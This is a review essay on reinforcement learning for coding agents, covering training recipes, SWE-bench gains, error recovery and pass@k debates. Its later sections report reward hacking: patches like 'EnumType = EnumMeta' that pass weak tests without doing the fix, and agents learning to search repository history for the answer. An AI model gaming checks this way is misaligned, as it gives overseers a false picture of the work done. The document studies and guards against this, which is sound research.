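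Golubev and colleagues found that discarding overlong attempts could make their agent loop more often. Together AI, however, found that discarding attempts that ran out of time, turns or context prevented or delayed a collapse in training. According to Together AI, an agent sometimes fixes a bug without realising it, then keeps editing random files until it reaches the limit, and rewarding that attempt would encourage the pointless editing. The two findings are compatible if Golubev and colleagues' overlong attempts were mostly failures and Together AI's included many successes the agent hadn't noticed. Keeping all such attempts in training but giving them a reward of 0 would address both problems.

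Several variations didn't work. After the team fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on Claude's demonstrations, 100 rounds of RL brought no improvement. RL on the SWE-smith and SWE-Gym task collections also brought little, and the model often failed every attempt at a task. The 19-point gain therefore comes from the best combination of tasks and starting model, and a team that chose either less well could have concluded that agentic RL hardly helps.

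Imitating a stronger model had produced similar scores by then. Golubev and colleagues list results reported by each model's developers. SWE-agent-LM-32B rose from 14.3% to 40.2% by learning from a stronger model, while SkyRL-Agent-14B, trained with RL, rose only from 18.0% to 21.6%. RL had no large advantage over imitation for models of this size, though a frontier company may have no stronger model to imitate.

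### Hints for tasks the model fails

Da, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI, which sells training data, gave a model hints during training so that more of its attempts would succeed (*Agent-RLVR*, 2025). They used 817 tasks and the same model as Golubev and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

When the model failed a task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the correct patch and the error messages to write a hint with a plan, an explanation of the error and the location of the code to change. For the invoicing bug, the hint might be to correct the date calculation in reminders.py as well as in dates.py. The model then tried again. Da and colleagues gave it no hints when they tested it.

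Da and colleagues trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same task. In each pair, one answer passed the tests and the other failed, and DPO makes the passing answer more likely relative to the failing one. They collected all the pairs before training, so the model never learned from new attempts as it improved. Some of the solutions came from Claude.

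| Training | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 9.4% |
| Imitation of successful attempts | 20.8% |
| DPO without hints | 19.8% |
| DPO with hints | 22.4% |

Da and colleagues' results don't support their claim that the hints are critical. They give a margin of error of about 3.6 points for the best score, so the three trained models may be equally good. Success without hints also wasn't especially rare, since the model solved an average of 138 of the 817 tasks (17%) without them and 165 with them. Hints might matter more on tasks that a model almost never solves.

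The training was also barely agentic, because the model followed a fixed sequence of steps based on Agentless instead of choosing its own commands. The result is better evidence about hints and single patches than about the 40-turn exercise.

### Whether a recipe can master 160 tasks

By 2026, much smaller models were starting from much higher scores. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that already solved 47.4% of SWE-bench Verified. They suspected that many reported improvements in agentic RL came from comparisons with badly tuned training recipes, so they tested the recipe first.

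In ordinary fine-tuning, a developer can check for bugs by testing whether a model memorises a small set of examples. Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to RL by repeatedly training a model on 160 R2E-Gym tasks that it had solved at least once in four attempts. If the training recipe is sound, the model should eventually solve nearly all of them and continue to do so.

| Recipe | Success on the 160 tasks |
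|---|---|
| Prime-RL, a public asynchronous recipe | Reached about 70%, then collapsed by the 11th pass through the tasks |
| SkyRL, a public synchronous recipe | Reached about 70%, fell to 36% within two updates, then recovered |
| Stricter rules for earning a reward | Levelled off at 74.5%, then began to collapse on the 42nd pass |
| Stricter rules and a check of the model's raw output | Stayed around 80% without collapsing |
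| All of the above, with fixes to the training system | Averaged 95.8% over passes 200 to 230 |

The stricter rules prevent the harness from hiding the model's mistakes. Harnesses often correct a badly written command or send back a hint, then let the agent continue. If the attempt succeeds, training reinforces the bad command along with the rest of the attempt. Liu and colleagues ended an attempt with a reward of 0 as soon as the model broke the format or ran out of turns. They had to check the raw text because the software that reads commands repairs many errors without reporting them. In one test, they gave a command two conflicting values. The standard programs they tried for reading this format used the second value, which deleted a folder instead of listing files.

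The system fixes concern asynchronous training. Because of rounding differences, the software that generates rollouts and the software that updates the model assigned different probabilities to the same token. Liu and colleagues more than halved this mismatch. They also recalculated the model's stored record of earlier text after every update, and spread requests more evenly across the six GPUs generating rollouts. One GPU had been handling 186 requests while the others had 8, so its rollouts were often too old to use. Balancing the load cut discarded rollouts from 27 per update to fewer than 1, and the time per update from 22 minutes to 11.6.

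They use a simple model to explain why the test matters for longer runs. Suppose each update teaches the model a fraction *g* of the tasks it can't yet do, and makes it forget a fraction *d* of those it can. Its success rate then settles at

*q* = *g* / (*g* + *d*)

If *g* is 10% and *d* is 2%, the model never gets beyond 83%. Forgetting does little to slow early progress because the model has little to forget at that point.

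Liu and colleagues say that neither more data nor a larger model removes this ceiling. That is true only if the rate of forgetting stays the same, and one of their later results suggests that a larger model may forget more slowly. In a long run on a larger collection of tasks, they stopped training on those the model had mastered and later retested some of them. The 4-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 95% at step 350 to 85% at step 500, while a 9-billion-parameter model on the same tasks and settings stayed at about 97%.

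Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-4B on 3,606 R2E-Gym tasks without changing the issues or the tests. After 340 updates and 43,520 rollouts on a single machine with eight GPUs, its score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 47.4% to 62.0%. A competing project, FrogNano, had reached 61.5% from the same model by generating new tasks during training, but it used about six times as many rollouts. Liu and colleagues chose the saved version of the model that scored highest on SWE-bench Verified, so 62.0% slightly overstates its ability. But the score stayed near 60% for more than 200 updates, and the model also improved from 25.0% to 38.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that they didn't use to choose the version.

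Smaller choices also had large effects. With a length penalty, the score rose to 60.0% by update 250, then collapsed to 20.3% by update 350. Golubev and colleagues had used a length penalty without a collapse, so its effect depends on the rest of the training setup. Averaging each rollout separately, instead of counting all tokens equally as DAPO does, lowered the score by 3.4 points.

### Tests that accept a wrong patch

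The usual check on a repository task is to run the task's tests before and after applying the real fix, but this can miss tests that also accept a wrong fix. Liu and colleagues estimated how common such tests are.

They began with 21,099 tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE, of which 17,861 passed the usual check. For each of these, an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B wrote patches that a programmer might submit but that didn't fix the issue, then ran the task's own tests on them. In 5,351 tasks, or 30%, a wrong patch earned the full reward. The agent also wrote correct patches that differed from the real one, and in another 17.6% of tasks the tests rejected a correct patch.

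Snowflake, the software company where several of the researchers work, gives an example from a hardware-design library. The issue asks the developers to rename `EnumMeta` to `EnumType`, as Python has done. The 20 tests only check that the name `EnumType` exists, so a patch can pass them all by adding the line `EnumType = EnumMeta` and renaming nothing.

The agent decided which patches were wrong, so some of the 5,351 verdicts may be mistaken. It could also have missed wrong patches that would have passed in other tasks. A training comparison gives better evidence for the finding. Liu and colleagues trained the model twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests and once with tests strengthened to reject the wrong patches. The model scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps with the stronger tests, but never got above 55.5% in 350 steps with the original ones.

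The run with the original tests looked better by training reward, but it was the worse of the two. By step 250, all eight of the model's attempts passed on 40.9% of its tasks, compared with 29.0% under the stronger tests. The tasks were identical, so much of the difference probably came from rewarding patches that didn't work.

Liu and colleagues also selected 7,500 tasks in which the issue, tests and real fix agreed, including 1,233 whose issues the agent had rewritten to state what the tests required. Training on these tasks produced scores 1.3 to 7.5 points higher than training on 7,500 rejected tasks at every checkpoint they compared. This difference overstates the benefit of filtering a normal collection, because the comparison set contained only rejected tasks, whereas 42% of the validated tasks were good enough to keep.

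Their best 4-billion-parameter model, trained in a long run on the 7,500 tasks, scored 65.0%, 3 points higher than the model trained on unchanged tasks. The improved data may not be the reason, because the run also used three collections instead of one and changed some training settings. On SWE-bench Pro, both models scored 38.3%. The two comparisons in which only the data changed are better evidence that repairing tasks helps.

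Agents can also earn a reward by looking up the answer. The containers for repository tasks often include the project's full history, which contains the real fix. In one run where Snowflake left the history in place, the share of attempts that searched it rose from about 5% to 99% within 200 steps. Liu and colleagues removed the history and blocked network access in both training and testing. In a separate test on 60 problems from SWE-bench Pro, these measures lowered an agent's score from 65% to 50%. Published scores from less protected environments may therefore be too high.

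### Tasks made from working code

The experiments described so far mostly used small bug fixes. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) made larger tasks from working software. Most of the researchers work at Xiaomi, and they trained its model MiMo-V2.5.

An agent chose a feature in an open-source project, removed the code behind it and wrote a description of what the feature should do. It then ran the original code and wrote tests based on the code's recorded behavior. The model being trained had to rebuild the feature. The median original solution was 142 lines long, and about two-thirds of the solutions changed at least two files. Because the method needs only source code, it also works for projects with no useful issues, documentation or tests.

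Ye and colleagues checked that the incomplete project always failed and the original solution always passed, by running the first twice and the second four times. They had one agent look for leaked copies of the answer, and another compare test results with its own judgement of whether each solution was correct. They then kept only tasks that a strong model solved sometimes but not always. This left 5,545 tasks from 3,185 codebases in 23 programming languages.

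They trained MiMo-V2.5 on these by GRPO, with 32 attempts per task, a reward of 1 or 0 and a limit of 500 turns. Its scores rose on all five outside benchmarks, including:

| Benchmark | Type of work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Repairing issues | 10.0% | 21.7% |
| ProgramBench | Building whole programs | 4.5% | 21.5% |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | Working in a command line | 63.7% | 72.2% |

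DeepSWE here is a benchmark published in 2026, unrelated to the 2025 model DeepSWE-Preview. The ProgramBench figures count programs that pass at least 95% of their tests. The other two benchmarks were SWE-bench Pro and a set of tasks that translate programs from C to Rust. Gains on such different work make it unlikely that the model had only learned to rebuild deleted features.

To measure the effect of adding tasks, Ye and colleagues trained separate copies of the model on smaller random samples and on about 8,000 tasks that they had not cleaned or filtered:

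| Training tasks | DeepSWE benchmark | CodeMidas tasks kept for testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 35.0% |
| 1,000 | 17.6% | 41.3% |
| 3,000 | 19.1% | 43.2% |
| 5,545 | 21.7% | 44.7% |
| 8,000 unfiltered | 17.1% | 40.2% |

Training on the first 1,000 tasks produced about two-thirds of the gain on both tests. Beyond that, the DeepSWE score rose at a rate of about 5.6 points per tenfold increase in tasks. Training on the 8,000 unfiltered tasks gave no better a score on DeepSWE than training on 1,000 filtered ones, although on SWE-bench Pro it came within 0.6 points of the score from the full set.

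The differences in results between the filtered sets may be partly chance. Ye and colleagues list a batch size of 32 and compare results over 70 steps. If each step used 32 tasks, 70 steps would need only 2,240, so the runs on 3,000 and 5,545 tasks would both have seen only new tasks from the same source. The 1,000-task run is consistent with this, since it did best at step 30, about when it would have used every task once. The results would then be good evidence that new tasks help more than repeats, but weak evidence that 5,545 tasks are better than 3,000.

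### How much of the difference is the starting model

The scores from 2026 are about 20 points higher than those from 2025, and the models are much smaller. This could mean that RL had become far more effective, but the scores before training suggest otherwise:

| Starting model | Experiment | Before RL | After RL | Points gained | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, after imitation | Golubev and colleagues, 2025 | 20.5% | 39.0% | 18.5 | 23% |
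| Qwen3-32B | Together AI, 2025 | 23.0% | 42.2% | 19.2 | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, unchanged tasks | Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 47.4% | 62.0% | 14.6 | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, repaired tasks | Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 47.4% | 65.0% | 17.6 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, repaired tasks | Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 56.2% | 65.7% | 9.5 | 22% |

After Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with RL on unchanged tasks in 2026, it scored 19.8 points higher than DeepSWE-Preview, which was trained in 2025. Before RL, it was 24.4 points ahead of DeepSWE-Preview's starting model, so RL added 4.6 points less in 2026 than in 2025. However, RL removed a slightly larger share of failures in 2026. On either measure, the starting model accounts for most of the difference between the two years' final scores.

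RL did come to need fewer computing resources. Both runs used tasks from R2E-Gym, but Liu and colleagues used fewer than half as many rollouts and 8 GPUs instead of 64. Some of that reduction comes from using newer chips and training a model with an eighth as many parameters.

However, the better starting models' lead may not be due to pretraining alone. A model with 4 billion parameters that already solves 47.4% of repository issues has almost certainly had a lot of training in agent work. Alibaba had been scaling up agentic RL since at least July 2025, and it could have used the resulting larger models to teach smaller ones. If so, part of the 24.4-point lead came from earlier agentic training, and the RL gain in the table includes only what a second team added afterward.

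Differences between harnesses make the comparison less exact. Liu and colleagues list a score of 56.4% for a Qwen3.5-9B model that the developers of Agent Lightning had trained by RL. In Liu and colleagues' own harness, the same starting model scored 56.2% without extra training. They tested on 483 of the 500 problems because the other 17 didn't work in their isolated environment or had other faults.

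### Who reported the gains and who checked them

Companies produced all of these results, and most had a commercial interest in them. Nebius, where Golubev and colleagues did their work, and Together AI rent out computing power for training models. Scale AI sells data, Snowflake sells AI software, and Xiaomi was training its own model.

Outside researchers have checked some scores more thoroughly than the training that produced them. Liu and colleagues downloaded FrogNano's finished model and tested it in their own isolated environment. With the same harness its developers used, it scored 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified, close to the 61.5% they reported. With a different harness, it scored 56.4%. This confirms that the model is about as good as its developers said, but it doesn't show that repeating their training recipe would produce the same result.

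Liu and colleagues' tests of Prime-RL and SkyRL come closer to repeating someone else's training. Neither recipe kept its early gains, but this doesn't contradict the original results, because Liu and colleagues adapted both to a different model and a much smaller set of tasks. Together AI released the data, code and logs for DeepSWE-Preview, so other teams could repeat that run.

Teams using different models, tasks and software have found that RL in code repositories can add 10 to 20 points on SWE-bench Verified, which makes the general finding more certain than any single score. Comparisons between recipes are less certain, because Liu and colleagues ran most of theirs only once and saw differences of about 2 points between runs of the same recipe.

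### What small models can show about frontier runs

A company can use small models to look for faults in training cheaply before it starts a large run. A test that accepts the incorrect patch `EnumType = EnumMeta` will reward it whatever the size of the model that writes it, and a larger model may be better at finding such patches. Errors in how the training software calculates probabilities can also affect models of any size.

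The size of the gain is harder to generalize to frontier models. A frontier model would already solve most R2E-Gym tasks, and it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed. Even for Qwen3.5-4B, about half of the early attempts were in groups that all passed or all failed. Frontier companies need harder tasks, on which the gains could be larger or smaller. They also have many more tasks. For example, DeepSeek used nearly seven times as many repository tasks for V3.2 as Liu and colleagues used in their run on unchanged data.

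A stronger model that gains less than a weaker one on SWE-bench Verified may still have learned as much. Qwen3.5-9B gained 9.5 points on that benchmark, while the smaller model trained on the same collection gained 17.6. On the second version of SWE-bench Pro, both gained between 21 and 22 points, and Qwen3.5-9B finished more than 10 points ahead.

These experiments support Greenblatt's premise that agentic training brings large gains, at least for models that start with modest scores. They provide less evidence about whether a jump was still to come in 2025, because that depends on how much agentic training the leading companies had already done. Liu and colleagues raised a small model's score by 14.6 points even though it had probably already had a lot of agentic training, so a model of that size could still improve.

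## Which abilities agentic training strengthens and which it leaves behind

A higher score on SWE-bench Verified doesn't show which of a model's abilities improved. After agentic training, a model might choose better commands throughout a task, or it might make just as many mistakes as before but repair more of them. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that the second explanation fits better, at least for small models.

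### The same state before and after training

Zhu and colleagues trained two Alibaba models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, mainly with GRPO. Their main tests used four interactive tasks. In DeepCoder-MT, the model submits a program for a coding problem, sees the unit test results and can revise the program, for up to 10 turns. FrozenLake is a simple game where the model must cross a grid without falling into a hole. The other two tasks involve calling software tools (BFCL) and querying a database (InterCode-SQL).

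To compare single decisions, they used DeepCoder-MT and FrozenLake, where a program can grade each action:

1. They collected states from the middle of attempts, half from the model before training and half from the trained model. Each state included the full history of the attempt so far.
2. In each state, both versions of Qwen3-4B proposed 16 next actions.
3. They graded the actions and took each version's average. In DeepCoder-MT, the grade was the share of unit tests that the submitted program passed. In FrozenLake, it was the exact value of the move, assuming the best possible moves afterwards.
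4. They counted the states in which the trained version had the higher average.

They then deliberately introduced errors and repeated the comparison in the states just after them. In FrozenLake, they made a random move that took the player further from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, they had a weaker model rewrite the program so that it passed fewer tests.

| Measure | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
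| States in which the trained model chose better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| States just after an error in which it chose better | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Success from an error state, before training | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Success from an error state, after training | 38.5% | 51.3% |

In ordinary states, the trained model's choices were no better on average, and perhaps slightly worse. They tended to be worse early in an attempt and better later.

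This pattern developed during training. On DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for a whole attempt rose by 0.331, while the average grade of a single program fell by 0.097. This is partly because an attempt that ends with a working program earns the same reward whether the first draft was nearly right or hopeless, so training does little to improve first drafts.

The grades in DeepCoder-MT may underrate the trained model. Programmers sometimes run an incomplete program to see what it prints, and an agent that did this would get a low grade for a useful action. This can't explain the FrozenLake result, because the only possible actions in FrozenLake are moves.

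A model may also detect damage done by a weaker model more easily than its own misunderstanding. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial errors only approximate real ones, but they also collected 191 real tool-call errors on BFCL, about half from each version of the model. The trained model corrected 41.4% of them with its next action, compared with 27.2% for the untrained one.

### Why recovery matters more on long tasks

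A model can complete more tasks without making fewer mistakes if it gets better at repairing them. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a task takes 50 steps, an agent gets each step right 97% of the time, and any unrepaired mistake ruins the task. The agent succeeds 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 22% of the time. If it catches and repairs half its mistakes, only 1.5% of steps do lasting damage, and it succeeds 0.985⁵⁰ ≈ 47% of the time. On a five-step task, repairing half the mistakes raises success only from 86% to 93%.

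Now suppose training also makes the agent slightly careless, so that it gets 4% of steps wrong instead of 3%. It still does better than before if it has time for repairs. If it has no spare turns, it can't use its new skill and does worse:

| Agent | Success with time for repairs | Success with no time for repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of steps wrong, no repairs | 22% | 22% |
| 3% of steps wrong, repairs half | 47% | 22% |
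| 4% of steps wrong, repairs half | 36% | 13% |

Zhu and colleagues found much the same when they limited the number of turns. The table below gives the share of DeepCoder-MT problems that Qwen3-8B solved at least once in eight attempts. The last column is for BudgetMix, their modified version of the training.

| Share of the 10-turn budget | Before training | After ordinary RL | After BudgetMix |
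|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 42.8% | 31.5% | 45.5% |
| 50% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 59.8% |
| 75% | 54.6% | 60.8% | 64.6% |
| 100% | 56.8% | 66.5% | 66.8% |

With the full turn budget, ordinary RL beat the untrained model in all eight combinations of model and task. With a quarter of the turns, it did worse than the untrained model in seven combinations and matched it in the other. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks are impossible in so few turns, but a model can in principle solve any DeepCoder-MT problem with its first submission.

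BudgetMix changes only the number of turns available in training. For each task, it picks a random budget between 10% and 100% of the maximum, tells the model how many turns it has, and gives no reward if the model runs out. Averaged over the four tasks, two models and three RL algorithms, BudgetMix beat ordinary RL by 7.5 points at a quarter of the maximum budget and by about 1 point at the full budget. It also largely prevented the decline in single-step quality. The decline therefore seems to come from always training with plenty of turns, and developers can avoid much of it with this small change to training.

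Another possible fix is to reward each step. This worked in FrozenLake, where Zhu and colleagues could calculate the exact value of every move. They couldn't do that for BFCL, and even GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a judge, did not grade steps reliably enough to solve the problem.

An agent's first drafts matter even when a developer lets it run for hundreds of turns, because turns cost money and an agent can't repair every mistake. Skill at recovering from errors doesn't help much if the agent deletes a customer database that has no backup.

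### Whether RL adds abilities or makes them more reliable

A model's pass@1 can rise because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it now reliably solves problems that it used to solve occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model makes *n* attempts at a problem and *c* of them succeed, the standard estimate is

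pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* all failed.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure to study single-turn training in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same for programming problems. In one maths run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

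Suppose a base model fixes one bug in 10% of its attempts and a second bug in 2%. After RL, it fixes the first in 60% of its attempts and never fixes the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 6% to 30%, but its average pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%. RL can easily miss the second bug because, at a 2% success rate, 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, and the model learns nothing about the bug from those groups.

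Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had mostly made existing abilities more reliable, while reducing variety somewhat. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's solutions improved no matter how many attempts it was allowed.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. Answers on the AIME maths competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if the answer was right and a second model judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, the RL model they tested stayed ahead of its base model for every number of attempts up to 1,024.

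Yue and colleagues had already checked whether the base model's correct answers were luck. They read its solutions to the hardest problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school maths problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. Those samples are small, but luck is also a poor explanation for their programming results, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by accident. Wen and colleagues' reply therefore weakens the maths result more than the programming result, which is the one that matters for software. However, Wen and colleagues cite another team whose RL model kept its lead on contest programming problems, so the programming result may not hold for every training run.

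Other researchers accept the limit for plain RL and have looked for ways past it. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for maths problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near that limit, then ran RL, and repeated both steps for a total of three rounds. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while plain RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view, because the new solution methods came from a teacher.

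*Select and Improve* (2026) reports something similar for problems that chain several calculations. After a model had seen two-part examples, RL taught it to solve chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, RL did not improve performance, even though the model could already do each part separately.

### Whether agents escape the limit

Yue and colleagues suggested that the limit might come from a lack of interaction with an environment. An agent can get new information from its environment and use it in its next step, while a single-turn model has only the prompt on every attempt.

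To test this, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao et al., 2026) introduced pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds when each may take up to *T* turns. For example, an agent asked for the nationality of a film's director must first search for the director's name, so it can't look up the answer in one turn even with a thousand attempts.

A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 200 search questions, once by imitation and once by RL. The table shows how many questions out of 100 each version solved at least once in 64 attempts.

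| Type of question | Before training | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues claim that RL expands what agents can do on tasks that need one search to build on another, but their evidence is thin. In each search category, RL solved five questions that the base model didn't and failed one that the base model solved, so the gain was no larger for dependent searches than for separate ones. A split at least as uneven as five to one would happen by chance about 22% of the time. The evidence that RL does better than imitation on dependent searches is stronger, since RL solved nine questions that imitation didn't and imitation solved only one that RL didn't.

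Zhu and colleagues provide broader evidence. Their RL models stayed ahead of the base models for up to 128 attempts on all four main tasks, and the pattern also held on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

A model can pass this limit without learning any new kind of step. Suppose it gets each of 50 steps right 85% of the time and can't repair mistakes. It will complete the task about once in 3,400 attempts, so 128 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises its reliability to 97% per step, it will complete the task about once in five attempts, using only steps the base model could already do. Zhu and colleagues found some support for this on Terminal-Bench, where the base model assigned the trained model's individual actions nearly as high a probability as its own.

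Results for repository repair are mixed. On SWE-bench Verified, *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model scored 57.8% after fine-tuning and 61.4% after RL. With eight attempts per issue, the scores were 70.2% and 70.8%, so most of RL's advantage disappeared, as Yue and colleagues would expect. However, the eight-attempt scores could understate the difference if they depend on how well a program picks one patch from the eight. By contrast, Golubev and colleagues' agent solved more issues in one attempt after training than the original model had solved in ten. But that training included imitation as well as RL, so RL may not account for all of the improvement.

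### Recovery in real repositories

The single-step results of Zhu and colleagues come from a 4-billion-parameter model, and none of their four main tasks involves repairing a repository. In *FC-SWE*, Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied recovery from failed patches on SWE-bench Verified, though again with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. When a patch failed, they restored the repository to its original state, showed the agent the failed patch and the test output, and let it try again.

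The experiment compared three versions of the model: one with no extra training, one with ordinary RL, and one with RL that included practice at second attempts.

| Version | Solved at the first attempt | Share of failures solved at the second | Solved within two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 27.9% | 11.6% | 36.3% |
| Ordinary RL | 38.9% | 15.7% | 48.5% |
| RL with recovery practice | 41.7% | 19.0% | 52.8% |

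Ordinary RL improved the model's ability to recover from a failed patch, even though it never trained the model on second attempts. The improvement is probably larger than it looks, because the trained model had already solved many of the easier issues, leaving harder ones for the second attempt. But for both the untrained model and the model with ordinary RL, starting from scratch worked better than trying again with the failed patch and test output. Only the model trained on recovery did better with that feedback than with a fresh attempt.

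Liufu and colleagues gave each attempt its own reward. Suppose the agent's first patch for the invoicing bug changes only dates.py and fails, and its second also corrects reminders.py and passes. If the final result determined the reward for both attempts, training would reward the incomplete patch too. With separate rewards, the first attempt gets 0 and the second gets 1.

The version with recovery practice also made up to twice as many attempts per training update, so some of its lead may come from the extra experience. The two-attempt scores aren't comparable with ordinary benchmark scores, because the agent sees output from the benchmark's own tests. A programmer asking for a bug fix often has no such tests.

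In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a much larger model, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 expert-written software and command-line tasks. They work at Surge AI, which sells training data. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried, including from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-bench Pro and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE. On SWE-Marathon, which gives an agent hours to build a complete system, it went from 1 success in 20 to 5 in 20.

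Before training, most of the model's failures on the DeepSWE benchmark were near misses, and the median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. Mehta and colleagues compared attempts from before and after training. In the earlier attempts, the model commonly forgot a requirement, tested only the cases its code already handled, broke something that used to work, or relied on an assumption it hadn't checked. The trained model avoided these faults. However, the researchers read only pairs in which the trained model had succeeded and the original had failed, so the comparison can't show how often the trained model still makes the same mistakes.

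The trained model also took fewer steps on the DeepSWE benchmark, with a median of 98 instead of 150. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that agentic training mainly teaches models to repair mistakes, since repairs take extra steps. A large model may gain more from checking its work before it makes a mistake, or the difference may come from the training tasks. So Zhu and colleagues' finding that single steps don't improve may not apply to frontier models.

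### Why models do best when they can check their own work

Greenblatt's 2026 post for Redwood Research gives a broader account of why models do very well on some software tasks but not others. The post is informed opinion based on his own projects and results he had seen, and he withheld the details of several tasks.

He sorts tasks into three groups. In the first, a model can easily check its work as it goes, such as when it has to make a program pass a clear set of tests. In the second, a developer can score the result during training, but the model can't easily check it while working. In the third, the result is hard for anyone to check. He thinks models are much better at the first group than at the second, and that the gap between the second and third is smaller.

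If he is right, being able to check work during a task helps a model more than being able to train on the task. Checking lets the model repair its mistakes. In the toy calculation, halving the share of mistakes that go unrepaired roughly doubles the number of steps the agent can complete at a 50% success rate, and an agent that repaired every mistake could continue indefinitely. Greenblatt uses a similar argument to explain why time horizons on easily checked software might grow at an increasing rate.

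Constant checking works best on software that a programmer can build piece by piece. Greenblatt expects it to help less with software that runs many processes at once or depends on difficult algorithms, because the programmer may need to get the overall design right first.

He also thinks that models have poor "taste" and "judgment" (making sensible choices when the right one isn't obvious), and that these are improving substantially more slowly than general agentic ability. He suggests this may be because models get their judgment mostly from pretraining or from RL in the same field, and it doesn't transfer well to other fields. He estimates that pretraining progress is two to three times slower than AI progress overall. If so, more agentic training on software would widen the gap between how well models do on tasks with clear tests and on tasks that depend on judgment.

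His experience with two very large software projects fits this. He estimates that the projects would take a person 3 to 30 years, and that his agents completed 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work, mostly on their own. The agents sometimes chose the wrong thing to work on, and they tended to decide they were finished before trying any serious improvements. These choices weren't disastrous because the agents could keep testing and revising.

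Ordinary work gives agents less opportunity to do this. Greenblatt estimates that models' time horizon on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies is about a third to a half of their horizon on METR's tasks.

### Passing the tests and writing good code

Verifiers also reward behavior that no programmer wants. A model is "reward hacking" when it raises its score by exploiting the check instead of doing the task. Agentic training creates more opportunities for this than single-turn training, because an agent can look through files and run commands. In Snowflake's run with the projects' histories left in place, for instance, the model went from rarely searching those histories to almost always doing so.

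Liu and colleagues' matched runs suggest that training can also teach a model to write code that satisfies weak tests. Neither result shows how often commercial models behave this way, since their developers may use stronger tests and remove the answers.

Rewards can also discourage some shortcuts. Mehta and colleagues gave an attempt partial credit for each part of the requested change that worked, but no reward at all if it broke any existing behaviour covered by their tests:

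reward = (share of new checks passed) × (1 if every old test passes, otherwise 0)

A patch that passes 3 of 12 new checks earns 0.25, but one that passes all 12 and breaks the reminder emails earns nothing, so an agent can't earn more by breaking an old feature to add a new one. Partial credit also helps on hard tasks, as it did for Wang and Ammanabrolu, because it can distinguish better attempts from worse ones even when none fully succeeds.

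Neither part of this reward measures code quality. In the invoicing example, an agent can pass every test by correcting the date calculation separately in dates.py and reminders.py. A maintainer would probably prefer one shared function, because someone who changes the calculation later may miss one of the copies and bring the bug back. Training that rewards only test results does not favour the shared function, and may favour the duplicate if it takes fewer turns to write.

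This may be part of why Redwood Research's Greenblatt found that the code from his large projects was low quality, even where the tests were clear. He had told the agents to tidy their code periodically, but still had to remind them. He has since developed methods that he thinks would have made most of the code acceptable, though probably still very poor in places. He also suspects that some of the apparently stupid things models do in research projects come from poor incentives in RL rather than a lack of ability. He can't test this with those projects, because he didn't compare the same model before and after RL.

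## Whether software-engineering ability jumped in 2025 and 2026

GPT-5 was the first clear test of these forecasts. Its time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes fell a little short of the 2 hours 45 minutes Greenblatt had predicted, and far short of the 6 hours he would have counted as a jump. At 80% success, the horizon was 25 minutes, up from 20 minutes for o3, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. A commenter on Greenblatt's July post pointed out that excluding spurious failures would raise the main figure to 2 hours 41 minutes, within 4 minutes of Greenblatt's forecast.

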